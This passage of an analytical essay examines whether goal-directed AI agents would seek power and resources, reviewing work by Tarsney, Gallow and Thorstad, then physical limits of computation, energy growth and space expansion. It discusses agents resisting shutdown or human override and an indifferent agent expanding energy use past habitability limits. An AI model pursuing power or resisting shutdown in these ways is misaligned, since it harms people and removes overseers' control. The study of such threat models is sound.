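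A case with ten outcomes shows why. One device, the veto, lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving equal chances for the other nine. Another, the booster, lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, which gives that outcome a probability of 3/12 and the others 1/12 each. Agents that value one outcome at 0 and nine at 1 get 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the booster, so they all prefer the veto. Agents that value one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 get 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the booster, so they all prefer the booster. Both populations treat the outcomes alike, so any ranking of the two devices is wrong for one of the populations. (Tarsney's full proof adds a little variation so that every pattern of preferences is possible.) An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal may therefore be unable to tell which of two resources it will choose.

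The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes every possible lottery, so no agent in the model would prefer any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, but getting it can still have a cost. Suppose success is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. The hard-to-please agent with a small budget already has a position worth 0.5, so it will try if its chance of success is above 50%. The easy-to-please agent's position is worth 0.95, so it needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents unless they already had very good prospects or faced very high costs. In a world of many comparable powers, where nobody has a realistic chance of gaining such power, instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

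### What ten times as many options are worth

To calculate how strongly an agent prefers more options, we need to assume something about how its values are distributed. Tarsney mentions independent uniform values between 0 and 1 as a tractable case. Suppose the agent must choose how many options to gather before it learns what each one is worth, and then uses the best. On average, *n* random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the expected value of the best option is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 0.667 for two options, 0.909 for ten and 0.990 for a hundred.

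If gathering options takes time, the agent must weigh a better choice later against a worse one now. Going from 2 options to 10 is worth the delay if the discount factor exceeds 0.667/0.909, or about 0.73. Going from 10 to 100 requires a factor above 0.92, and from 100 to 1,000, one above 0.99. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an agent with 100 options would not wait eleven weeks even for an unlimited number.

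This sharp decline depends on the uniform distribution, in which no option can be worth more than twice the average. Values may instead be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few options are worth far more than the rest. For example, suppose the probability that an option is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. The expected value of the best option then grows roughly with the square root of the number of options, from 2.7 with two options to 5.7 with ten and 17.7 with a hundred. The table gives the longest worthwhile wait at a discount rate of 5% a year. In its last column, each option has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing.

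| Increase in options | Uniform values | Heavy-tailed values | Rare prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 6.4 years | 15.5 years | 32 years |
| 10 to 100 | 1.7 years | 23.4 years | 39 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 67 days | 23.6 years | 9.3 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 days | 23.6 years | 8 hours |

With heavy-tailed values, each tenfold increase in the number of options justifies about the same wait. Each additional option still adds less than the last, but the gain shrinks much more slowly than with uniform values. If each new option costs 0.2% of an average option's value, an agent with uniform values stops at 31 options, while one with these heavy-tailed values continues to about 49,000.

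The rare-prize agent resembles Tarsney's hard-to-please agents, whose utility has an upper limit. It values additional options highly until it has probably found a prize, and hardly at all after that. So an upper limit on utility guarantees that the gains from more options eventually shrink, but the agent may acquire a great deal first. A satiable goal, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy, has such a limit.

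The calculation also assumes that the values of different options are independent. In practice, similar options usually have similar values. A hundred options made up of ten copies each of ten different things are worth no more than the ten. A larger stock of raw material may mostly add copies, and the uniform figures would then overstate its value.

### Random desires and the cost of pursuit

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what it would tend to do. He distinguishes whether power would be useful to have from whether it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Options can also have drawbacks after an agent gets them. A longer menu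 takes longer to read, and having more choices than others may cause resentment.

Gallow objects to the argument that resources would cost a superintelligence very little. A cost is something an agent does not want, he says, so the argument assumes something about desires that are supposed to be unknown. He is right about part of the cost. How much an agent minds spending energy on a rocket launch depends on its goal, but better engineering can reduce the energy needed whatever the agent wants. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spends acquiring resources it doesn't need for the trip delays the milk.

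Gallow considers an agent with random desires. No outcome is favored in advance, and how much the agent wants one outcome gives no information about how much it wants another. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. When there are more than two plans, it is biased toward those that leave less to chance and toward first steps that leave more choices for later. In many decisions, it is also biased toward keeping its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias toward acquiring resources.

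*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of Gallow's paper, uses a game to show how strong the bias toward later choices can be. Each day, the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If there are a hundred prizes with independent random values, and the agent knows them all, it takes the first prize only if that one is the best, so it has a 99% probability of waiting on the first day.

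But this game has no penalty for waiting. If declining the first prize halved the value of all the others, the probability of waiting would fall to 49.5% for uniform values but would still be 96% for the heavy-tailed distribution above. The strength of the bias depends on how much value an agent loses by keeping its options open and on how much better the best option is than the rest, so random desires alone don't imply either a strong bias or a weak one.

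Gallow cautions that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but very few choose either. A bias toward choices that may lead to more choices can also work against survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. All else equal, an agent with Gallow's random desires is much more likely to start with roulette, because more of its possible plans begin that way.

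A commenter on Gallow's draft objects that comparing complete plans in pairs misses the point of instrumental convergence. Any two plans may be equally likely to beat each other, while nearly all the best plans start with the same step, such as improving technology. In the commenter's example, an agent with a million time steps can make a million small changes to the world, or spend one step on technology and make 999,999 larger changes. Gallow answers that there is a bias toward improving technology because more plans begin that way, but a competing bias against it because those plans may leave more to chance. He doesn't know which is stronger. The commenter replies that better technology would still be useful in a fully predictable environment with the same number of actions either way.

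The commenter seems right about this example, but the improvement takes only a millionth of the available time. If it took half the time and made each change only slightly larger, many agents would do better to skip it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats the possibility of human override as a drawback for an agent whatever its goal, notes that Gallow still finds some biases but concedes that their size is an open question.

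### How much power, and the Dreamland case

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues leave open how much power an agent will seek. On their definition, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that gets into the best position to save whales or drink green tea is seeking power. The theorems therefore do not establish the catastrophic pursuit of power, which he distinguishes from ordinary pursuit. He adds that the result about shutdown may explain why an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but not why it would try to disempower humanity in the first place.

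A defender can reply that near-absolute power is a special case because it is the best position for almost any goal. That is a good reply for an agent that is likely to get such power without giving up much. How much power other agents seek depends on what they give up for it and how quickly its value declines, as with the agents that stop at 31 options and at 49,000.

Thorstad also questions what the theorems count. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere in the model. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favor going to Dreamland.

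If defenders of the theorem accept this conclusion, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, they abandon the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. Suppose there are ten places to settle outside Dreamland and a thousand inside, all with independent random values. The probability that the best place is in Dreamland is 99%. If we change only the assumption about the agent's goals, so that the thousand states in Dreamland share a single random value, the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

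Defenders can agree to count only differences that an agent might care about, but argue that the world outside Dreamland contains many of them, because extra matter or energy changes what an agent can build, unlike extra sheep to count, which change almost nothing. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a claim about what agents are likely to want. It also weakens the case for acquiring more of the same material once an agent has enough to build everything it values.

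Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values shows little about what it will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but he does not think luck alone explains why he values helping her more. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of arrangements that favor a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. He expects the same of an agent that is reasonably able to learn values and reasonably well trained.

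Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theory to agents that choose imperfectly or learn from experience, which answers the objection that real agents are never optimal. Which goals training will produce is a separate question. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have random goals, but he points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. He would most like to know how often an agent would seek power when it had only a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed.

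## Energy, heat and the physical limits of computation

In the theorems about power, the modeler chooses an agent's costs. For computing, which nearly any agent could use, physics determines some of those costs. Computing uses energy and gives off heat, and several physical laws limit how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. These laws are a natural place to look for a limit that does not depend on the agent's goal.

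### The energy needed to erase a bit

A bit is a unit of information that can be 0 or 1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whichever value it had before. The *Landauer limit*, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least heat that this releases:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

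Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit produces heat. At the finest level of detail, different starting states always lead to different end states. An erased bit ends as 0 whether it started as 0 or 1, so the information about its original value must go somewhere else. If it goes into another bit, the machine has only moved the information. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, their entropy (a measure of disorder) rises by at least k ln 2, which means at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T.

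The limit applies only to operations that lose information. John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that every logical operation had to give off about kT of heat, as Reilly and Lloyd (2025) recount in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. Landauer showed that this was too strict. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output and no information is lost. AND loses information because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1 and gives 0 in the other three cases, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the three occurred.

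A machine that erases bits in the ordinary way with a power supply of P watts can therefore erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second, where T is the temperature at which the whole machine gives off its heat. At room temperature, that is 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second per watt. Refrigerating the chip does not raise this limit, because even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder chip saves.

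### Computing without erasing

*Reversible computing* avoids erasure. In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps. One such step, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost because the gate keeps both inputs. A machine could in principle draw the energy for each step from a battery and return it afterward.

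Many reversible designs have to run slowly to save energy. They change their voltages gradually, and the energy they lose in each step is inversely proportional to how long the step takes. According to *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, the loss reaches zero only if the computer is infinitely slow.

An agent can make up for slow devices by building more of them. Suppose each device loses a/τ joules in a step lasting τ seconds. Then N devices perform N/τ steps per second and use Na/τ² watts. If the power supply is fixed at P, the total number of steps per second is

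R = √(NP/a).

With four times as many devices, each running at half the speed, the agent gets twice as much computing from the same power. A fixed supply of energy does not limit how much this idealized machine can compute, but each doubling takes four times as much hardware, so an agent short of energy would have a reason to acquire matter.

Real devices also leak energy while they wait, so running them too slowly wastes more energy than it saves. If a step of length τ loses a/τ + bτ, the lowest possible loss is 2√(ab), at τ = √(a/b). *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) derives that for a circuit to use a tenth of the energy at its most efficient speed, it has to run ten times slower, and the ratio of its leakage time to its settling time has to be a hundred times higher. This tradeoff applies to one family of designs. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing*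 (2022) proposes another, in which a bit's motion carries it through the step and the circuit recaptures the energy at the end. The calculated energy for a basic operation was below the Landauer limit for some of the 5,120 combinations of settings in that study.

Error correction also dissipates energy, because a computer that fixes a mistake has to erase the information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that an error probability of ε per step adds roughly ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy per step. With one error per million steps, the unavoidable heat is about a fifty-thousandth of the Landauer limit per step. The total still grows in proportion to the length of the computation, so a reversible computer that makes any errors cannot run forever on a fixed stock of energy.

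### Limits on speed and memory

The *Margolus–Levitin theorem* concerns speed. A quantum system with average energy E above its lowest level needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer therefore can't perform more than

2E/πħ

operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains. Unlike the Landauer limit, this one concerns energy that the machine holds, which it need not use up. Lloyd points out that working in parallel makes no difference. If the agent divides the energy among a thousand gates, each runs a thousand times slower.

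The *Bekenstein bound* concerns memory. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter 10 centimeters across, that is about 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, so it says little about any machine that someone might build.

Neither limit implies diminishing returns from acquiring more matter. Two kilograms allow twice as many operations per second as one, and at least twice as much memory. The limits cap what an agent can do with a given amount of matter, but an agent that wants to do more can get more matter.

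### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applies these ideas to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. By E = mc², the kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying by 2/πħ gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To estimate the laptop's memory, he assumes that all this energy takes the form of radiation filling the liter. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvins and could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

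Lloyd does not offer this laptop as a design. It would have to convert all its matter into energy and still control the state of every bit, and he compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Errors alone would probably rule it out. The laptop could get rid of them only by radiating them from its surface, so it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error per ten billion operations. Even at that rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, which is slightly more than the Sun's output and would carry energy equivalent to the laptop's own mass in less than a nanosecond.

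He also considers ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If every operation erased one bit at 300 kelvins, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, about 165 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine anywhere near that speed would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Computers that erase bits in the ordinary way would have trouble getting rid of heat long before they approached the quantum speed limit.

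### How far chips are from the Landauer limit

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by how much arithmetic they do per joule. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that KAIROS led the June 2026 list with 73.28 billion 64-bit operations per joule. AI systems mostly use shorter numbers, which take less energy. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists two leading AI chips, Nvidia's H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule and Meta's MTIA at up to 2.1 trillion. If efficiency has kept improving by 40% a year, the best chips of late 2026 perform about 4 trillion.

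The table compares these figures with the Landauer limit for one bit at 300 kelvins. The fourth row uses the central estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) for the highest efficiency conventional chips could ever reach. The last row uses Reilly and Lloyd's figure for a recent-generation transistor.

| Operation | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
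|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic, KAIROS | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 billion |
| 16-bit arithmetic, H100 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 250 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic, MTIA | 4.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 170 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic, best conventional chip | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 million |
| One logical operation, 5-nanometer transistor | 10⁻¹⁶ | 35,000 |

The first four rows overstate the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation involves many erasures. Ho and colleagues estimate that an ideal chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation, and that this count grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation would therefore switch 480 to 48,000. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses 5,000 to 500,000 times the minimum energy for a circuit of this kind. Reliable switching also takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, because heat could flip the bit if the energy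 barrier between 0 and 1 were lower.

Much of the energy a computer uses goes into moving information. According to Ho and colleagues, sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation, and fetching one bit from memory takes more than thirty times as much as the calculation. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) likewise finds that chips use more energy for communication than for computation. Better transistors alone would therefore not bring a computer close to the Landauer limit.

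Ho and colleagues expect conventional chips to stop improving at about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in each direction. At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years. The estimate excludes reversible designs, so it applies only to conventional chips. Living cells show that reliable machinery can come much closer to the physical minimum. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, cite an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for adding one amino acid to a protein, or about 110 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. However, cells do this much more slowly than chips perform operations.

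### Whether efficiency reduces the demand for energy

A more efficient computer needs less energy for a given task, but it also does more with each joule, which makes energy better value for money. Whether total energy use rises or falls depends on what the agent would do with extra computing. Suppose the agent gets C = ηE units of computing from E joules, where η is its efficiency, and every joule costs the same. The table shows what the marginal condition implies when η doubles.

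| How the agent values computing | Energy it acquires after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| It has one fixed task | Half as much |
| Value approaches an upper limit, as −1/C | 71% as much |
| Value grows as the logarithm of C | The same |
| Value grows as the square root of C | Twice as much |
| Value grows in proportion to C | All it can reach, if a joule was already worth its cost |

Greater efficiency increases energy demand when the value of computing grows faster than logarithmically with the amount of computing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect an economy run by AI to reinvest its energy savings in more computing at machine speed. Their essay is speculative and treats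 the paradox as close to a law. However, the first rows of the table show that an agent with limited uses for computing would save the energy.

So far, demand has grown much faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading AI models was doubling every year as of 2025, even though hardware was becoming about 40% more efficient each year. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months. These figures fit the lower rows of the table, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since companies were also investing more because the models had become more useful.

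Reaching a limit on efficiency would not reduce demand, but it would make the price of energy matter more. Ho and colleagues note that electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If hardware became almost free, electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would still limit conventional chips to about 10²² 16-bit operations per dollar, by their central estimate. After that, computing could become cheaper only if energy did, which would give an advanced agent a strong reason to build its own power plants.

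### How long growth could last

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon energy demand would reach various limits if it kept growing at a constant rate. For a supply that arrives continuously, such as sunlight, the calculation is

t = ln(L/D)/r,

where D is demand today, L is the limit and r is the growth rate. Because of the logarithm, a limit a million times higher takes only a few times longer to reach.

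They start from the 633 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) that humanity uses each year. If demand grew 3% a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's whole output in about 1,020. At 15% growth, those times fall to 61 and 204 years. They also estimate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit, in about 333 years at 3% growth and 67 at 15%. Fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would take more than twice as long at either rate, so heat on Earth would become intolerable long before fusion fuel ran out.

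The 15% comes from the recent growth of data centers, but the formula applies it to all human energy use. By Nachtrieb and Smith's own figures, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Their model also takes growth as an input, so growth doesn't slow when energy becomes expensive, although they mention that high prices, better efficiency and a shortage of training data could slow it. They also leave out climate change from carbon emissions. In a separate simulation, where AI's demand grows by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%, solar panels cover Earth's land by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out in 2200.

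Another way to separate AI from other energy use is to consider only data centers, which used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 billion watts. The table shows how long this power use would take to reach several thresholds with growth compounded annually. The two warming thresholds assume that the energy comes from fuel or reactors on Earth.

| Threshold | Watts | Years at 15% | Years at 3% |
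|---|---|---|---|
| All human energy use today | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 42 | 199 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 87 | 411 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42 °C | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 102 | 483 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 107 | 506 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 261 | 1,234 |

The dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. Doubling the starting figure would bring every date forward by only five years at 15% growth and 23 years at 3%. There is no good reason to expect any growth rate to hold for centuries. The calculation shows only that the Sun's output, which seems inexhaustible next to present demand, would not support very many centuries of steady growth. Shortages of chips and grid connections already restrict growth and could slow it long before then.

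### Heat that harms living things and heat that harms machines

The warming thresholds in the table come from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the planet has to radiate it into space. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square meter on average. If technology adds Q watts per square meter, the surface temperature rises from T₀ to T, where

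(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + Q/238.

Q is now only about 0.04 watts per square meter, while greenhouse gases trap about 2.7. A Q of about 20 would warm the planet by 6 °C, which might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, according to a simulation that Balbi and Lingam cite. With 12 °C of warming, large areas would become too hot for humans and most other mammals. With about 42 °C, the planet could begin to lose its oceans. The equation leaves out feedbacks such as changes in the atmosphere, so the real warming would probably be greater.

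Solar power on the ground heats the planet less, because most of the sunlight would have warmed it anyway. Perfectly black panels add only the 30% or so that Earth would have reflected. An agent could then use about 3.3 times as much power for the same warming, but if its power use grew 15% a year, it would gain less than nine years. Power beamed down from space would add its full heat.

These limits apply to living things. Machines can work at much higher temperatures, though modern chips generally run below about 100 °C. Scharf and Witkowski note that silicon melts at about 1,410 °C, and that a mechanical computer made of tungsten could in principle run at up to 3,422 °C. Nachtrieb and Smith's Kelvin limit is the boiling point of water, at which the planet becomes uninhabitable, but this is not a fundamental limit for hardware.

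A machine that is short of surface area can erase more bits per second by running hotter. A surface radiates heat in proportion to T⁴, where T is its absolute temperature, while each erasure takes energy in proportion to T. The rate of erasure per square meter can therefore rise as T³. Doubling the temperature lets the machine erase eight times as many bits per second, but takes sixteen times as much power. An agent therefore has a reason to run hot when energy is plentiful and space is scarce, and to spread out and run cool when the reverse is true.

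An Earth without greenhouse gases, covered in machines at 100 °C, could radiate about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ watts of waste heat in addition to the sunlight it absorbs. That is more than forty times the waste heat that would warm the present Earth by 6 °C. An agent that did not care about living things could keep increasing its energy use by 15% a year for another 27 years after passing the 6 °C threshold, or by 3% a year for another 126. An agent that still needed human technicians or a working food supply would have a reason to stop sooner.

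Moving the computers into space would keep their heat off the planet, but they would still need cooling. Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a machine there can cool itself only by radiation. Radiating each gigawatt takes about 2.2 square kilometers of surface at 300 kelvins and one-sixteenth as much at 600 kelvins. Even a slight concern for life on Earth might justify that extra equipment, but an indifferent agent would move only if space had cheaper energy or more room.

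### Computing with the whole Sun

A *Dyson sphere* is a hypothetical swarm of collectors that captures all of a star's light. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) estimates that one around the Sun could perform about 10⁴⁷ logical operations per second at the Landauer limit. A larger one could perform more, because spreading the same heat over a greater area lowers the temperature and so the energy needed for each erasure. But the temperature falls only as the fourth root of the area, so doubling the computation requires sixteen times the area.

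These steeply diminishing returns can lead an agent to stop building well below any physical limit. Suppose the agent values computing in proportion to its amount, and a sphere of standard size costs 10 to build and provides computing worth 100. Doubling the area adds about 19 to the value and 10 to the cost, so the agent builds the larger sphere. Doubling it again adds 22.5 to the value and 20 to the cost, which is barely worthwhile. The next doubling would add only 27 to the value and 40 to the cost, so the agent stops, even though physics would allow it to build more.

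*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) argues that the relevant temperature is that of the sphere's surface, not that of the surrounding space. Waiting for a colder universe would therefore help only an agent whose machines could cool with it. Reversible computing might allow far more than 10⁴⁷ operations per second, but the sphere would still have to radiate away the heat from error correction.

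### Rate limits, and when they give a reason to stop

The Sun supplies energy at a limited rate. This limits the total computation an agent can do only if something ends the computation, such as a deadline in the agent's goal or the death of the Sun. An agent that wants results soon has a stronger reason to acquire additional sources of power.

A cap on power does not necessarily cap how fast an agent improves. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the Landauer limit to convert a facility's power and temperature into a maximum number of bit erasures per second, and from that derives a maximum rate of improvement. In the model, a system with capability I improves no faster than Φ(I) × φ, where φ depends on the power supply and Φ(I) describes how much better a more capable system is at improving itself. Capability can't become infinite in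 a finite time if Φ(I) grows no faster than I, but a power cap alone doesn't rule this out if Φ(I) grows as I². For example, if capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.1 × I² per year, it becomes infinite after ten years on constant power. No real system would do that, but the example shows that the result depends on an assumption about how Φ(I) grows, which the Landauer limit doesn't determine.

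The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, comes closest to giving an agent a reason to stop. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips would use energy on every check that erases information or corrects errors, but this matters only if the agent has another use for the energy.

Suppose a correct count is worth 1 to the agent, there is a 10% chance that the present count is wrong, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is worth 0.09, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If the agent also values tulips, and the energy for one check could grow tulips worth 0.001, it stops after two checks. If its computers were ten times as efficient, it would check three times and still use less than a sixth as much energy. An agent that cared only about the paperclips would have no competing use for the energy, so it would keep checking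 as long as it could find more. The Landauer limit would determine only how many checks it could make.

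## Distance, delay and expansion beyond the solar system

An agent that already captures all of the Sun's output can get more energy from starlight only by going to other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so the agent must wait to reach distant resources, and the wait gets longer as it spreads outward. Distance therefore limits how fast the agent can acquire resources. Because the universe is expanding, distance also limits how much the agent can ever reach.

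### Growth as the cube of time

Suppose that probes leave the Sun in every direction at a steady speed *v*. After *t* years, they have covered a sphere with a radius of *vt* and a volume of (4/3)π*v*³*t*³. If the density of matter is the same everywhere, the agent's resources are

R(t) = kt³,

where *k* depends on the density and the speed. The agent gains 3kt² per year, so its total grows at a yearly rate of 3kt²/kt³ = 3/t. That is 3% after 100 years, 1% after 300 and 0.3% after 1,000. Faster probes increase *k* but leave the growth rate at 3/t, so expansion alone can't support constant percentage growth forever.

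Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses cubic growth to model the potential value of a civilization that settles space. Cubic growth is a long-run maximum. The Milky Way is a fairly thin disk, so once the sphere of settlement is wider than the disk is thick, the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the square of time. When probes reach the edge of the galaxy, that number nearly stops growing until they reach another galaxy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, says that cosmologists often treat matter as evenly distributed only at scales above about 300 million light-years.

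### What discounting does to distant regions

Suppose an agent has a discount rate of 1% a year and values resources in proportion to their amount. A region it reaches after 1,000 years is worth e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, of what the same region would be worth today. If the cubic expansion continued forever, its total present value would be 6k/r³, where *r* is the discount rate. The agent would value this as much as immediately receiving everything within 182 years' travel. Regions more than 1,000 years away contribute less than 0.3% of the total.

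Discounting greatly reduces what the agent would pay now for the whole expansion, but it does not end the expansion while each new step stays short. The discounted value of everything the agent holds starts to fall at the 300-year mark, when growth drops below 1%, but the decision to expand further depends on whether the next region is worth its own cost. A probe that leaves the frontier in year 5,000 for a star ten light-years farther out can still repay its cost within decades. As Bostrom argued, discounting to the present shrinks that cost and that gain equally.

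An agent that does not discount the future gives full value to a region it reaches after 1,000 years. If its holdings grow with the cube of time, seven-eighths of what it holds at any time came from the second half of the expansion, so most of what it will ever own is far away and arrives late. Such an agent cares mainly about how far it can eventually get. It would wait 1,000 years for probes that were 1% faster, because they would eventually reach about 3% more volume.

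### Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate in detail the resources an agent would need for such an expansion. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when the universe has had so much time and room to produce them. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task that a person can perform.

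One proposed plan begins with a square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back for more mining. If each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit, the machines use up the whole planet in about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The collectors then form a Dyson swarm around the Sun that converts a third of its output into useful energy.

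The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, that send probes directly to other galaxies. Each is a von Neumann probe whose payload, the *replicator*, can copy itself and build another swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about one gram can grow into an oak tree. The launchers supply the initial speed, so a probe needs fuel only to stop. The table shows their estimates for different ways of stopping. The last two rows show how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launches.

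| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Galaxies in reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
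| Launch time, 500-ton replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them, which works best for very distant targets. The 500-ton replicator comes from a conservative 1980 design by Freitas. Even with that design, an agent could cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000 by aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there.

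### The assumptions behind the six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At these speeds, a tiny grain can destroy a probe. The number of probes an agent must send for one to arrive is

exp(dAρ),

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the fastest probes and the farthest galaxies, this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust, it would be 31¹⁰, or more than 700 trillion. If every galaxy needed that many, the antimatter launches would take the swarm nearly five billion years. They say that this much dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group, the small set of galaxies that gravity binds to ours. By their own formula, however, the original 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough at a tenth of the distance,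 which leaves about four million galaxies in reach.

The probe's shape also matters in the formula. The estimate assumes that every probe can fold up to a cross-section of one square centimeter while it coasts. At that width, a 35-ton probe made of solid uranium would be a rod about 18 kilometers long. A probe of more ordinary shape would hit far more dust and would need a good shield. The paper mentions shielding as a possibility but leaves it out of the estimate.

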